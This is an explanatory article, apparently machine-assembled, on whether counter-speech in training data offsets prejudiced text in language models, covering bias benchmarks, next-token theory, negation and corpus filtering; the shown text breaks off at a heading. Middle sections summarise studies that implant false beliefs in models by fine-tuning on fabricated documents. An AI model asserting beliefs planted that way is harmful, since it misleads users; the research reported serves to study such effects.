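# Does counter-speech in training data offset prejudiced text in language models?

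## Prejudiced text, counter-speech and how a model's stance is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a corpus, an enormous collection of text taken mostly from the web. Any corpus drawn from the open web contains attacks on groups of people, including stereotypes, slurs, and jokes at the expense of women or migrants. It also contains counter-speech, in which people answer those attacks. Developers often filter out the attacks before training, and the filters tend to remove some of the counter-speech too. Experiments can test whether a model trained on both ends up less prejudiced than one trained on the attacks alone, but the question is hard to settle because "less prejudiced" can mean several things and the usual tests measure different ones.

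### How a language model learns from text

Training happens in stages. The first and longest is pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a somewhat higher probability. Over billions or trillions of tokens, this pushes up the sum

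$$\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The same sum returns below as a test of stereotyping.

That sum does not depend on whether a sentence is true or decent. "Northerners are stingy" counts the same way in a forum rant as in a sociologist's list of regional clichés, and only the surrounding text differs.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations that contain good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Post-training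 uses far less text than pretraining but has a large effect on how the model responds. A chatbot's refusal to tell a racist joke is therefore little evidence of what it learned in pretraining, and a result about base models may not hold after post-training.

### Attacks and replies

Prejudiced text asserts or presupposes something demeaning about a social group. Many remarks presuppose a stereotype without stating it. Caponetto and Cepollaro, in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, imagine a man who sees a woman getting into a large car. He might say that women can't drive, or only that her husband will no doubt park it for her. His friends would pick up the same stereotype from either remark.

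Philosophers usually define counter-speech by its aim. For Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023), in *Counterspeech*, it is communication that tries to counteract the potential harm of other speech, whether or not it succeeds. A corpus records words and not aims, so for training data a definition by content is more workable: counter-speech is text that answers prejudiced text by denying it, refuting it, condemning it or offering another account. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, give examples of eight strategies, among them humour, counter-questions and pointing out hypocrisy. For a model that learns from the words themselves, the more important difference is how much of the attack a reply repeats. Suppose someone writes "People from the valley are lazy." The main forms of reply might run:

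- Denial: "That's not true. People from the valley aren't lazy."
- Evidence: "The labour survey has the valley working the same hours as everywhere else."
- Condemnation: "That's an ugly way to talk about your neighbours."
- Alternative account: "The valley crews worked through two storms last winter to get the power back on."

The denial repeats the attack almost word for word. The condemnation expresses disapproval but gives no reason to think the claim is false. The alternative account never mentions laziness, so anyone searching a corpus for counter-speech would probably miss it.

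Some replies state a prejudice that the original remark only implied. One of Caponetto and Cepollaro's responses to the parking remark is to ask whether the speaker assumes she can't park because she's a woman. Philosophers call this blocking. It makes the implied content explicit, so that others can contest it. In a transcript of that conversation, only the reply would put the stereotype into words. A pointed silence, which the same chapter treats as a possible form of counter-speech, would leave no text for a model to learn from.

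These cases involve the distinction between use and mention. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and applies the distinction to hate speech and misinformation. The attacker uses a harmful phrase, and the person replying mentions it to object. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies, the longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words. People writing informally also tend to leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023 but far behind current ones, misclassified 20% of the replies to hate as uses when asked to sort the texts. A model in pretraining is not told to separate uses from mentions and can only infer the difference from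 the neighbouring words.

The hope that replies can undo attacks predates language models. In *Whitney v. California (1927)*, reprinted by the National Constitution Center, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, if there is time for discussion to expose falsehoods, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". Philosophers of language have since worried that a reply can repeat what it opposes. Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, traces this worry to Mary Kate McGowan and Robert Simpson: drawing attention to an association is easier than withdrawing it, so a flat denial may keep the stereotype at the centre of the conversation. Lepoutre recommends "positive" counter-speech, which affirms something incompatible with the stereotype without mentioning the stereotype, much like the alternative account above. In people, the danger now looks smaller than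 it once did. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that corrections generally do not backfire by making a false claim familiar, even when readers had not seen the claim before, though results were mixed among readers sceptical of the correction. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* also cites failed replications of the familiarity effect. However, this research concerns factual misinformation, and human memory is at best a loose guide to the effects of next-token training.

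### What the tests capture

The oldest common tests measure association, or how readily a model links a group with a trait. For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), American crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe. For example, one sentence describes a discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and in its twin the astrophysicist is male. The final set has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50 counts as neutral. The three models in the original experiment scored 60.5, 64.1 and 67.0.

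Those three were masked models, an older design that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. Nangia and colleagues scored only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ, so that a sentence with "John" would not score higher than one with "Shaniqua" merely because "John" is a more common name. They knew of no tractable way to do the same for next-token models. One common workaround compares the probabilities of whole sentences. *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on compliance risks in model training, does this with the sum given earlier, so the frequency of the group's name affects the score again. This complicates research on counter-speech, because adding replies to a corpus also adds mentions of the group, which could shift the score for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes.

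Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, offer the model three options instead of two. For the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, again with 50 as the ideal. The unrelated option yields a language modelling score, $lms$, the percentage of cases in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one. A combined score joins them:

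$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

A model with $lms = 90$ and $ss = 60$ has a combined score of 72. A model that picks at random has a perfect stereotype score of 50, but its combined score is only 50 because its language modelling score is 50.

A score of 50 on either test is an average over many items, so a model with strong stereotypes about some groups and reversed stereotypes about others could reach it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the short, isolated sentences of CrowS-Pairs leave out context. The probability a model assigns to a sentence also doesn't establish whether the model would endorse it. A corpus full of remarks like "it's a myth that girls are soft" could plausibly strengthen the link between "girls" and "soft" while making the model more likely to reject the claim when asked.

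Other tests score the text a model writes. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from a web corpus, spread evenly across four bands of toxicity, and cut each one in half. A model continues the first half 25 times, and an automatic classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the toxicity probability was 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after non-toxic ones. Because both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, a model can score badly even when most of its output is harmless.

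The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This overlaps with prejudice but is not the same. A courteous paragraph on why women make poor surgeons may score low, while a furious reply to it may score high. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool, and reports that it systematically misses implicit hate speech and that an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Perspective API also judges each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking or to whom.

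Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change, so scores from different years are not comparable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49% and changed the order of 37 models on a well-known leaderboard. Older toxicity figures are therefore best for comparing models scored at the same time within one study. New scores will be impossible after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

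Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues released the ToxiGen dataset in 2022 to capture prejudice that a rudeness score misses. It consists of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some benign, mostly without slurs. Researchers use the statements as prompts and often score the completions with a classifier trained on the same dataset. That classifier missed 78% of the hateful statements that Gligorić and colleagues tested, while Perspective's toxicity score missed 37%, though the error margins were wide. A lower toxicity score from either tool may mean only that the model has become more polite.

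Stance, the side a model takes, needs a different kind of test. Researchers show the model a statement, typically about policy, such as "The country should admit more refugees", and record whether it agrees. With a base model, they can compare the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree" as the next word. This test comes closest to measuring endorsement, but answers can shift with the wording of the question or the order of the options, and a post-trained model may decline to pick a side. Results about political stance are also only partial evidence about prejudice, since someone can oppose a higher refugee quota without thinking less of refugees.

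### Three meanings of "neutralise"

The claim that counter-speech neutralises prejudiced text could mean that the model ends up with no net stance, as one would expect if attacks and replies cancelled out. Such a model would agree with plainly worded demeaning claims no more often than it disagreed, and across pairs of sentences it would favour the stereotype about half the time. This is a slightly odd goal, because most people would prefer a model that rejects false and demeaning claims to one that stays neutral on them.

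Neutralising could also mean limiting prejudice to contexts that call for it. The model would still be able to write dialogue for a bigoted character or finish a quotation in a history of segregation, but it would not volunteer the same views when answering an ordinary question. Testing this requires putting the same claim into different contexts. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic prompts suggests that it was far from meeting this standard. However, some of those prompts may have encouraged toxic text. Gehman and colleagues noticed that the innocuous-looking prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark.

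On a third reading, the prejudice remains after pretraining but is easier to remove later through post-training or steering (shifting a model's internal activations while it generates text). To test that, researchers have to give two models pretrained on different corpora the same treatment and compare them afterwards. Measurements taken before the treatment could mislead, since the model that starts out more toxic might end up less toxic than the other.

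A study can support one of these meanings without supporting the others, and may even count against them. For example, a model might agree that "people from the valley are lazy" when the prompt resembles a forum thread and disagree when it resembles a newspaper. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the model would have no net stance, but anyone who wrote to it in the style of a forum would still get prejudiced answers. Similarly, if adding counter-speech to a corpus left the CrowS-Pairs score unchanged at 60, that would be evidence against cancellation, but the same model might still respond better to detoxification.

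## What next-token training predicts when a corpus argues both sides

Next-token training rewards a model for matching the text it trains on, including text that disagrees with other text in the corpus. A model that generates text that agrees with a demeaning claim in forum threads, and text that rejects it in newspaper articles, may therefore have learned its corpus well. In that case, the effect of counter-speech depends on which passages the model treats as the same kind of context, which the training objective only partly determines.

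### Matching the corpus, disagreements included

Take a single context $c$, meaning the text up to some point, and let $q(x \mid c)$ be the share of cases in which the corpus continues it with token $x$. On average, the quantity that training pushes up is

$$\sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\log p(x \mid c) = -H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the continuations are, and it depends only on the corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so a model scores best when it reproduces those frequencies. Suppose 60% of the continuations endorse a claim and 40% reject it. A model that gives endorsement a probability of 60% scores −0.673 on average, using natural logarithms. The average score is −0.693 at a probability of 50% and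 −0.984 at 90%.

Replies therefore don't cancel out attacks. With equal numbers of each, the ideal model would endorse the claim in half of its samples and reject it in the other half. It would have no net stance, but someone who asked it the same question twice could easily get a bigoted answer.

Few contexts longer than a handful of words ever recur exactly, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. One useful idealisation sorts text by its source $s$, which could be a website, a type of author or a register:

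$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{next} \mid s, \text{context})$$

The first factor is the probability that the text so far came from source $s$, and the second is the probability of each continuation given that source. For a corpus, this follows from the law of total probability, but whether models behave this way is an empirical question. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same form, with hidden "concepts" in place of sources, to explain how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. They proved that, for a model that fits its pretraining text perfectly, the weight shifts to the right concept as the prompt includes more examples, provided the concepts differ enough. Small models they trained on synthetic text showed the same ability, which depended on the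 text having hidden concepts. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) cautions that a real model may not compute a weighted average, and that its behaviour may jump from one pattern to another.

### A thousand documents about one claim

Imagine a corpus of a million documents, of which 1,000 discuss the claim that a group, G, is lazy. Of these, 600 assert it and 400 rebut it, so the balance is 60:40. The association between "G" and "lazy" is a separate matter, and it depends on how people word their rebuttals. A standard measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

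$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{G}, \text{lazy}) = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{G}, \text{lazy})}{p(\text{G})\,p(\text{lazy})}$$

Here $p(\text{G}, \text{lazy})$ is the share of documents that contain both words. A PMI of 0 means the words co-occur as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles that rate. Because PMI is easy to compute, researchers can compare it with the stereotypes they measure in models.

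If every rebuttal quotes the claim, all 1,000 documents contain the words "G are lazy". Suppose 10,000 documents in the corpus mention G, 20,000 contain "lazy", and the two words never appear together outside the 1,000. They would appear together in 200 documents by chance, so the PMI is $\log_2(1000/200)$, or 2.32. If the rebuttals say only that G are as hard-working as anyone, the phrase appears 600 times and the PMI is 1.61. Deleting the 400 rebuttals would give 1.67. Compared with having no rebuttals, rebuttals that quote the claim therefore strengthen the association considerably, while rebuttals that avoid quoting it weaken the association only slightly. The stance of the corpus is 60:40 in favor of the claim with either wording.

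Suppose one forum holds 540 of the attacks and 40 of the rebuttals, while all other sites hold 60 attacks and 360 rebuttals. The endorsement rate is then 93% on the forum (540 of 580) and 14% elsewhere (60 of 420), but still 60% overall.

A prompt with no hint of its source would get endorsement 60% of the time, but a single hint can change that rate considerably. By Bayes' rule, a phrase ten times as common on the forum as elsewhere raises the odds of the forum from 580:420 to 5,800:420, and endorsement rises to 88%. A phrase ten times as common elsewhere lowers endorsement to 24%. Most real prompts contain several such hints in their spelling, formality and layout, so the overall balance may describe few of the answers people get.

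### Three rival predictions

The example suggests three predictions about adding counter-speech to a corpus. If the effect depends on balance, a model's endorsement of a prejudiced claim rises with the ratio of attacks to rebuttals, wherever they appear and however they are worded. If it depends on association, the model becomes more prejudiced the more often the group and the trait appear together, so a rebuttal that quotes the claim increases prejudice. If it depends on context, endorsement rises with the ratio within sources that resemble the prompt, and rebuttals help mainly in contexts like those they appear in.

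Adding another 400 rebuttals to the example would separate the three:

| Where the 400 new rebuttals go | Balance: endorsement | Association: link between G and "lazy" | Context: endorsement in forum-style prompts | Context: endorsement in other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, quoting the claim | 43% | Stronger | 55% | 14% |
| Forum, not quoting it | 43% | About the same | 55% | 14% |
| Other sites, quoting the claim | 43% | Stronger | 93% | 7% |
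| Other sites, not quoting it | 43% | About the same | 93% | 7% |

Results on forum-style prompts can distinguish the balance, context and association forecasts when the new rebuttals appear on other sites. A fall from 93% towards 43% would favour balance, no change would favour context, and a rise only when the rebuttals quote the claim would favour association. Researchers would have to report results for the two prompt styles separately. If they pooled them in the corpus's proportions, context would also predict 43% in every row, and the result would seem to support balance. More than one forecast could be right, since association might determine scores on sentence-pair tests like CrowS-Pairs while context determines what the model agrees with.

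Answers to direct questions can also overstate how much training changed a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, and the models gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game whose choices depended on the same facts, the models made choices based on the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

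Some of the cleanest evidence for balance comes from *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), in which Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and algebra problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions followed one consistent rule and were as common as the correct ones, the correct solutions received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from differences in length, and larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, landed within a point of 50%. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions 60 to 40, the models preferred the error in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90%. Correctness gave a solution no clear advantage. The same held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov had consistently swapped names, such as replacing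 every "France" with "Japan". But these corpora gave no cue about which version would follow, so balance and context predict much the same thing.

Errors received less probability when they took many unpredictable forms. In that case, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, although only half of the solutions in the corpus were correct. This offers little reassurance about prejudice, because stereotypes are closer to the consistent kind of error. People repeat the same few claims in similar words, whereas replies vary. Krestnikov also points out that comparing a single version from each side favours the side with fewer versions. Suppose a corpus contains 600 identical attacks and 900 rebuttals split evenly among four wordings. A model that matched these frequencies perfectly would produce the attack 40% of the time, but the attack would still be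 its most likely single continuation, because each wording of the rebuttal would have only 15%. Tests that compare one sentence with another could therefore overstate how prejudiced such a model is.

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) uses real corpora to compare how often models make unsupported medical claims with how many documents support those claims. For both OLMo and Alpaca, two openly available models, the proportion of supporting documents predicted the rate of these claims better than their raw number did. This suggests that balance matters more than repetition, although a raw count is only a rough stand-in for PMI. Context also seems to matter. All four general-purpose models in the study denied that there is any evidence of microchips in vaccines, but two of them gave technical-sounding explanations when asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", a question that takes the claim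 for granted, as a believer's writing would.

The most direct test of the mixture idea is a toy experiment in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023). They invented arithmetic operators, each with a "true" and a "false" meaning, and trained a tiny model on equations that began with the name of a fictional author. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. They then tested the model on an operator that some authors had never used in training. The model extended the most truthful and most untruthful authors' habits to that operator only if the training data contained a group of authors who were truthful across all operators. When each author was truthful about different operators, no clear pattern emerged.

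Simple classifiers could recover both the true answer and the false one from the same model's internal activations, whichever author's name came first. If larger models work this way, counter-speech adds a second answer without erasing the first. In a related experiment with Alpaca, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, as though the model had switched to a different kind of author. A single token named the source for the toy model, but real models must infer it from style, and they may not weight sources by frequency alone. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models lean towards formal text when documents conflict. Joshi and colleagues could predict from Alpaca's activations, before it answered, whether it would be truthful, but this worked less well for questions about stereotypes than for those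 about economics, which is a reason for caution in applying these results to prejudice.

### Where the denial stands

A next-token model predicts each token only from those before it, so where a denial appears determines which predictions it can change. In the earlier example of 600 attacks and 400 rebuttals, what would an ideal model write after the bare words "G are"?

If the rebuttals read "G are not lazy", they differ from the prejudiced claim at the word after "G are". In the corpus, "lazy" follows "G are" 600 times and "not" follows it 400 times, so the predicted probability of "lazy" is 60%. The result is the same if the rebuttals read "G are as hard-working as anyone", with "as" in place of "not".

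If the counter-speech sentences read "It is a myth that G are lazy", the denial comes before the claim, and only the 600 attacks use "G are" without a denial in front of it. A model that distinguished the two contexts would complete "G are" on its own with "lazy" every time.

A denial after the claim, as in "G are lazy? That's false", is the natural order for online replies, because the attack comes first. The chain rule splits the probability of the whole passage:

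$$p(\text{claim, denial}) = p(\text{claim}) \times p(\text{denial} \mid \text{claim})$$

Repeating the claim raises the first factor, much as another attack would, while the denial can raise only the second. The ideal model would again complete "G are" with "lazy" every time, then deny it in 40% of cases. Those denials might still be useful when a user states the claim and asks for an opinion, because the claim is then already in the context.

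Real models do not keep contexts fully separate, although the analysis above assumes they do. Each training step changes parameters that many contexts share, so training a model to predict "lazy" after "It is a myth that G are" may also make that word more likely after "G are" alone. Attaching labels to harmful text during training carries the same risk.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of this leakage. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 machine-written documents that presented a false claim as fact. In some runs, every false document opened with a disclaimer that its purpose was to make models "believe something false". In others, a longer preamble also listed what was false. The disclaimers reduced belief in egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube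 law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, even though the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked. Most stereotypes don't contradict basic knowledge so blatantly, so the results for plausible claims are probably the better guide to prejudiced text.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. Context can therefore keep a model from adopting a false claim, but a warning at the top of a document may not be enough. One possible reason is that nearly all the fine-tuning text about the claim carried the warning, so training left open what the model should say without one. A web corpus is different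 because it contains attacks and rebuttals side by side. Slocum and colleagues also put every disclaimer before the claim, so they did not test denials inside or after it.

### What models do with "not"

Putting the denial inside the claim seems best in theory, but it works only if the model treats "not" as reversing the claim. Training text gives models many examples of negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports that about a quarter of English sentences contain one. Early models still handled negation badly. Google's BERT, a masked model, filled the gap in "A beagle is a type of ___" with "dog", and gave the same answer for "A beagle is not a type of ___".

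In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of masked models, and these could tell whether a sentence contained "not" with about 98% accuracy. They also trained a classifier to separate true from false statements, using sentences without "not". For the model RoBERTa, it correctly classified about 78% of such sentences but only 26% of negated ones, so it mostly gave a statement the same label with or without the "not".

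Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may encourage this. "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true of different boys, so a model is trained on the same ending after "was" and "was not". A corpus that argues both sides of a stereotype is similar, because "lazy" follows both "G are" and "G are not".

Next-token models also have trouble with negation. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found GPT-3 and InstructGPT, forerunners of ChatGPT, insensitive to negation on a range of tests. Newer models still make such mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that eight recent models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, with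 Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52%. Some of these failures may occur because the questions are odd, and a helpful reader could take them for typing errors.

The mechanism Yoon and colleagues describe is more worrying for counter-speech. In the open models they examined closely, negation weakened retrieval of the original answer and promoted a preferred alternative of the same type, such as another city. When a model was confident in its original answer, the weakening was often too slight to change it, so models repeated themselves most when they were most confident. By analogy, "not" might have the least effect on the most familiar stereotypes. Targeted training largely fixed the problem, raising the share of changed answers in one model from 58% to 97% on the type of question it trained on, and from 47% to 85% on other types. Still, these experiments tested a "not" in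 the prompt. The disclaimer experiments come closer to showing how well a model learns from negated sentences during pretraining.

How well a model understands a denial also depends on the denial's form. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as the separate word "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) finds that models understand negation better when it is an affix.

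A reply can also correct one detail and leave the damaging part in place. Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Misleading wording about arrests led models to generate claims that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training text gave the number as 24 instead of the inflated figure. Answering "most of G are lazy" with "only a few of them are" carries a similar risk. The positive counter-speech that Lepoutre recommends avoids both problems, since "G are as hard-working as anyone" contains no "not" and still trains the model on an alternative to "lazy" after "G are".

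## How much attacking and rebutting text corpora hold, and what filters remove

In the example of 600 attacks and 400 rebuttals, both counts are known. In real corpora, researchers have measured the share of hateful pages several times, with results from 0.2% to 6.4%, but hardly anyone has counted the rebuttals. Filters then change both numbers before training, so even a perfect count of the web would not give the balance in the training data.

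### Hateful pages

Most large text corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on 5.8 million of its pages from late 2020. A neural classifier trained on social media posts flagged 5.2% of them, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.0%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.4%. The detectors flagged different kinds of content. The word list found slurs, the statistical classifier also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and many of the neural classifier's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's rate also depends on an arbitrary minimum of three listed terms per page. A minimum of one would have raised the rate to 17.8%, and a minimum of ten would have lowered it to 1.2%.

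A debate about racial supremacy presumably includes people arguing against it, so these figures count replies as well as attacks. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate promotion from discussion. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 is a version of Common Crawl that Google researchers cleaned with simple rules, and FineWeb is a newer and much larger collection that also derives from Common Crawl. The labels cover five kinds of harm, including "hate and violence". For each kind, a page is toxic if it promotes the harm, topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and safe if it does neither.

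| Corpus | Detector and definition | Share of pages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Neural classifier, hate speech | 5.2% | Luccioni and Viviano |
| Common Crawl | Statistical classifier, hate speech | 4.0% | Luccioni and Viviano |
| Common Crawl | Three or more hateful terms | 6.4% | Luccioni and Viviano |
| Common Crawl | GPT-4o, hate and violence | 0.2% toxic, 1.2% topical | Mendu and colleagues |
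| C4 | GPT-4o, hate and violence | 0.3% toxic, 2.8% topical | Mendu and colleagues |
| FineWeb | GPT-4o, hate and violence | 0.3% toxic, 3.5% topical | Mendu and colleagues |

By this measure, pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by roughly six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. The ratio is higher in the cleaned corpora partly because their filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of news, law and health pages.

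The topical figures are not estimates of counter-speech. The topical class explicitly includes "educational counter-hate advocacy" and criticism of violent ideologies, so a charity's page debunking antisemitic myths belongs there. But so does an encyclopaedia's history of riots, which may not rebut anything. Some counter-speech also falls outside the class. A story about valley crews restoring power in a storm would count as safe, and a reply that abuses the attacker's own ethnic group could count as toxic. A forum thread gets a single label for hate and violence, regardless of how many of its posts attack or object.

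The labels are also least reliable for hate and violence, the category that matters most for this question. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o found 61% of the pages that the experts considered toxic in this category, and 73% of its flags were correct. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result to "reporting" pages, which relay a hateful statement or incident without endorsing it. This is the same confusion of use and mention, applied to whole pages. They also trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, to remove toxic pages from entire corpora while keeping topical ones. It found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic for hate and violence.

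### Replies

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how common counter-speech is in a pretraining corpus. Searching for a prejudiced phrase doesn't provide one, because the phrase appears both in text that asserts the prejudice and in text that rebuts it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a search engine for whole training corpora, tried on a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Among the top five exact matches for "vaccines cause autism", one page asserted the claim, one asked the question and answered "No", and one reported that a court had rejected it. The other two raised the question or described parents' lawsuits. This example is misinformation rather than prejudice, but a search for "G are lazy" would have the same problem.

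The closest thing to a prevalence figure comes from Reddit. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied subreddits, or forums within the site, devoted to hostility towards some group. Annotators read 336 pairs of comments and replies and found counter-speech in about 7%. That is about two dozen cases, all of them replies to newcomers in forums where most people share the prejudice, so the figure is weak evidence about the web at large. More usefully, the study found that comments a classifier detected as hateful were 13.5 times as likely as others to receive counter-speech. Attacks and replies therefore tend to appear on the same page, and many filters keep or delete whole pages.

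### How a filter deletes the reply with the attack

Word lists are the crudest method. To make C4, Google's researchers deleted every page that contained any entry on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". If a thread on one page opens with a listed slur and nine people object, the filter deletes all ten posts. If the opening post insults a group without using a listed word, but an objector names the slur it hints at, the objection triggers the deletion.

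Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were much longer than average, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to remove a page, so long discussions are especially likely to be lost. Only about 31% of the deleted pages were largely sexual. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted, and many of them were inoffensive. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes word lists and lists of banned sites as a popular way to filter.

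When a filter excludes a whole site, it removes every reply on that site. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that excluded all of 5ch, a huge anonymous forum, and any site where banned expressions appeared on more than a small share of pages. The developers knew this would block many harmless sites and accepted that in order to catch more harmful text.

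Classifiers can in principle tell an attack from an objection, but they often fail. When Gligorić and colleagues tested whether classifiers judged counter-speech to be hateful, the ToxiGen classifier wrongly flagged 24% of it, Perspective API's toxicity score flagged 20%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. The errors depended on whom the reply defended. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies to attacks on Jewish people, but only about 1% of replies to attacks on women or migrants. Errors were also more common in replies with quotation marks, even though these should show that the words are someone else's. On replies to misinformation, GPT-4's error rate was 25% with quotation marks and 10% without, perhaps because people tend to quote the most extreme language word for word.

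Better prompting can fix much of this. When Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, some worked examples, and an instruction to reason before answering, it flagged under 2% of the replies to hate, and its detection of real hate fell only from 80% to 78%. But filtering billions of pages this way is expensive, so developers usually rely on much smaller classifiers that give no reasons.

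Newer moderation systems still have a related problem with reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts labelled by people from the relevant communities. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two systems were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed" would have been, and only after the prompt spelled out the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, which is designed to screen chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Adding a line to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma that permitted reclaimed language lowered its scores for reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average, but it also lowered them for derogatory posts by 0.06, so the system had mostly become more lenient. Most of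 these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study concerns moderation, not corpus filtering, but the same ambiguity affects filters for pretraining data, which have even less information about who is speaking.

### Real replies are often rude

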